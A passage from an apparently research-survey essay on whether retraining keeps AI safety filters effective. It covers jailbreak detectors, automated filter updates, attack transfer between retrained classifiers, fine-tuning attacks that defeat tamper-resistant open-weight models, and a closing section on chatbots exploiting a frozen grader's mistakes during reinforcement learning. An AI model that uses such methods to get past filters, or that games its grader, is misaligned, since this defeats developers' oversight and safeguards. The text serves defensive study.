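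The weekly retraining needed no new human labels, because the detector trained on its own labels for the latest prompts. That works only if new jailbreaks look enough like old ones for the detector to label them correctly. Piet and colleagues found that widely shared jailbreaks changed slowly enough in 2023, but they assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. For unfamiliar jailbreaks, they added a monitor that combines a suspicious prompt with requests known to be harmful and checks whether the chatbot complies. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall than the detector did, but it caught some that the detector had not recognized.

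*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a small filter that updates itself whenever an input looks unlike its training data. Over a series of new attacks, the filter typically reached its best performance on each one after two update steps, though one attack took 38. These are training steps, so they don't measure how long users would be exposed.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates the filter it sells to other businesses. Once staff have confirmed a new threat and gathered at least 30 examples, AI agents generate about 4,000 training samples, check them, retrain the filter and test it. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the whole job. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats by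 itself. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language for which the agents generated poor data.

The table follows six of those threats. The scores, out of 100, take account of both missed attacks and false alarms.

| New threat, in order of retraining | Original filter | Just before its own round | Just after | Final filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
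| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each round of retraining fixed the problem it was meant to fix, and the improvement lasted through later rounds, partly because Sangfor retrains the filter from the same base model each time on the data from every round so far. But the company mostly had to see a threat before it could defend against it. Earlier rounds raised scores on the last five threats by only 3 to 11 points before each threat got its own round.

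The main tests used recorded traffic and reproductions of published attacks, so they don't show how long the filter would keep working against an attacker who adapted to the update. The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before anyone notices a threat, which may be the longest part. For bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds, nearly all of the delay comes before detection.

Automatic detection would shorten that delay, but it can miss threats that look ordinary. In tests by Ming and colleagues, AdaptiveGuard never detected either kind of misinformation, so it never learned to block it. Sangfor has people confirm each threat, partly because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples.

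In late 2025, an expert at the UK AI Security Institute needed about seven hours to break a leading system. Against a company that took 65 hours to respond, about the middle of Sangfor's old range, such an attacker would have a working attack 90 percent of the time. Cutting the response time to 20 hours would lower that to 74 percent. This rough calculation combines numbers from different systems, but it suggests that even responding three times as fast has a limited effect when attacks take only hours to find. Making each new version take longer to break would also help.

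### What carries over to a new model

How many hours the attacker spends depends partly on how well her old attacks work against the new version. The simplest retraining repeats the same training with a different random seed, which changes the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. This would add no information about attacks, but the new model might make mistakes on slightly different inputs.

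*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) describes attacks on a network that Gmail used to identify each attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the network's weights. By changing 10 bytes of a file, the researchers could make the network misidentify it 90 percent of the time. Attacks developed on one copy of the network succeeded 35 percent of the time on another copy trained with a different seed.

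Replay tests can overstate how much a defense has improved. Switching to the other copy would have cut the success of stored attacks by more than half, yet there is no reason to think that copy was any harder to attack directly. If a company retrains on known attacks and sees a similar drop, some of the drop may have occurred just because the weights changed.

The attacker can also recover much of what she loses. When the researchers trained several substitute networks and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once, the success rate against the unseen copy approached that of a direct attack. They then tried other ways of making the deployed network differ from the published one:

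- **Reading different parts of the file.** This helped against an attacker with one substitute network, but the success rate rose above 90 percent for an attacker who could train a very large number.
- **Adversarial training.** The network resisted changes up to the size used in its training, while larger ones succeeded nearly every time. Training it to resist 10 changed bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 percent, and training for 15 lowered it below 90 percent.
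- **Scrambling the input with a secret key.** An attacker who trained 512 substitutes with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. Google deployed this defense in Gmail.

The secret key worked best because attacks carry over poorly between networks trained with different keys. A company could use a new key for each release to make an attacker's earlier work less useful. The attacker could still target the deployed network directly by sending it many files. The researchers also doubt that scrambling would suit harder tasks, and a chatbot would have trouble with scrambled text.

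Adversarial training may even make attacks carry over better from one model to another. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 image-classifier designs and compared some of them with ordinary versions. They created attacked images with one network and tested them on others. The table shows the target networks' average accuracy, so a lower figure means the attack carried over better.

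| Network used to build the attack | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks built on ordinary networks fairly well, but did poorly against attacks built on other adversarially trained networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that this training leads different networks to rely on similar features, which gives them similar weaknesses.

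Their attacks could change each color value by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that changes this large can lower a network's accuracy just by degrading the image, so an attack can seem to carry over even though it has found no shared weakness. This probably inflates all four results to some degree, but it is less likely to explain the 35-point gap between the two figures for adversarially trained targets, because the limit was the same for both.

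Wang and colleagues limited an attacker's changes to an image to 4/255 in their main tests. They found the clearest shared weaknesses in purifiers, which try to remove those changes before a classifier sees the image. Attacks built on one purifier succeeded against others 80.4 percent of the time on average, even though the purifiers used a range of techniques. All the purifiers were paired with the same classifier, which made the attacker's job easier. But attacks built on weak purifiers worked poorly against strong ones, so the shared classifier does not fully explain the result.

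If defenses share weaknesses, switching between them at random is also less useful. In the two-by-two example, keeping the choice of filter secret helped the developer because each attack did badly against one of the filters, but it would not help against an attack that beats both.

These studies compare separate image or file classifiers, not successive versions of one chatbot. A new version of a chatbot may share more with its predecessor than two separate networks share with each other, which would help old attacks keep working. But its developer has also trained it on some of those attacks. In the Gemini tests, this training seems to have mattered more than the similarity, since most of the replayed injections failed against the new model.

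An attacker's method can still work after retraining has blocked her stored attacks. The original attacking program won no games against the defended versions of KataGo, but further training with about half of its original compute or less made it successful against them. Retraining KataGo therefore wasted only part of the attacker's earlier work.

### Released weights

Retraining doesn't protect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't update them. Attackers can also change the weights of their own copies by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples.

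Researchers have tried to build models that resist being trained to behave harmfully. Some defenses aim to stop the model from learning the behavior, while others aim to make it lose its general abilities if someone tries to teach it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined 15 such defenses and found that each was designed for a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains for only a few steps. They then tested six of them on four models with an attacker who simply kept training.

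They ran the attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs against defended models, and every run left the model more harmful than it was at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, but the increases varied widely, from 0.022 to 0.520. The defenses failed almost completely in the fastest training runs on Llama-3.1, where the six defended models ended with scores of 0.515 to 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

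One defense did hold, keeping the harmfulness of a model called Zephyr at or below 0.069. But it also lowered the model's score on a test of general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack began, so a developer using it would have given up much of the model's ability. In some other runs, harmfulness rose but the model also became less capable, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

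The longest attack used 9,000 examples and three passes through them. An attacker could easily train for longer, so Zloczower and colleagues cannot say whether the successful defense would last. A developer might prepare for longer attacks, but the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the released model. Comparing an open-weight model to a fixed program is fair, and if anything it understates what the attacker can do.

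### Frozen graders

A similar problem can arise inside a company, with no outside attacker. When developers train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, they often use another model, the grader, to score its answers, and they usually freeze the grader's weights during the run. The chatbot then has thousands of steps in which to find answers that score well because of the grader's mistakes, much as a fuzzer searches for bugs in a fixed target. Developers can pause training, have people label the chatbot's latest answers, retrain the grader on them and continue. The 2025 self-play experiment, in which attacks stayed more varied when the defender kept learning, is indirect evidence that retraining the grader could stop the chatbot from relying on a single mistake. The chatbot might then find others, so the developers would need to check its high-scoring answers again after each update.
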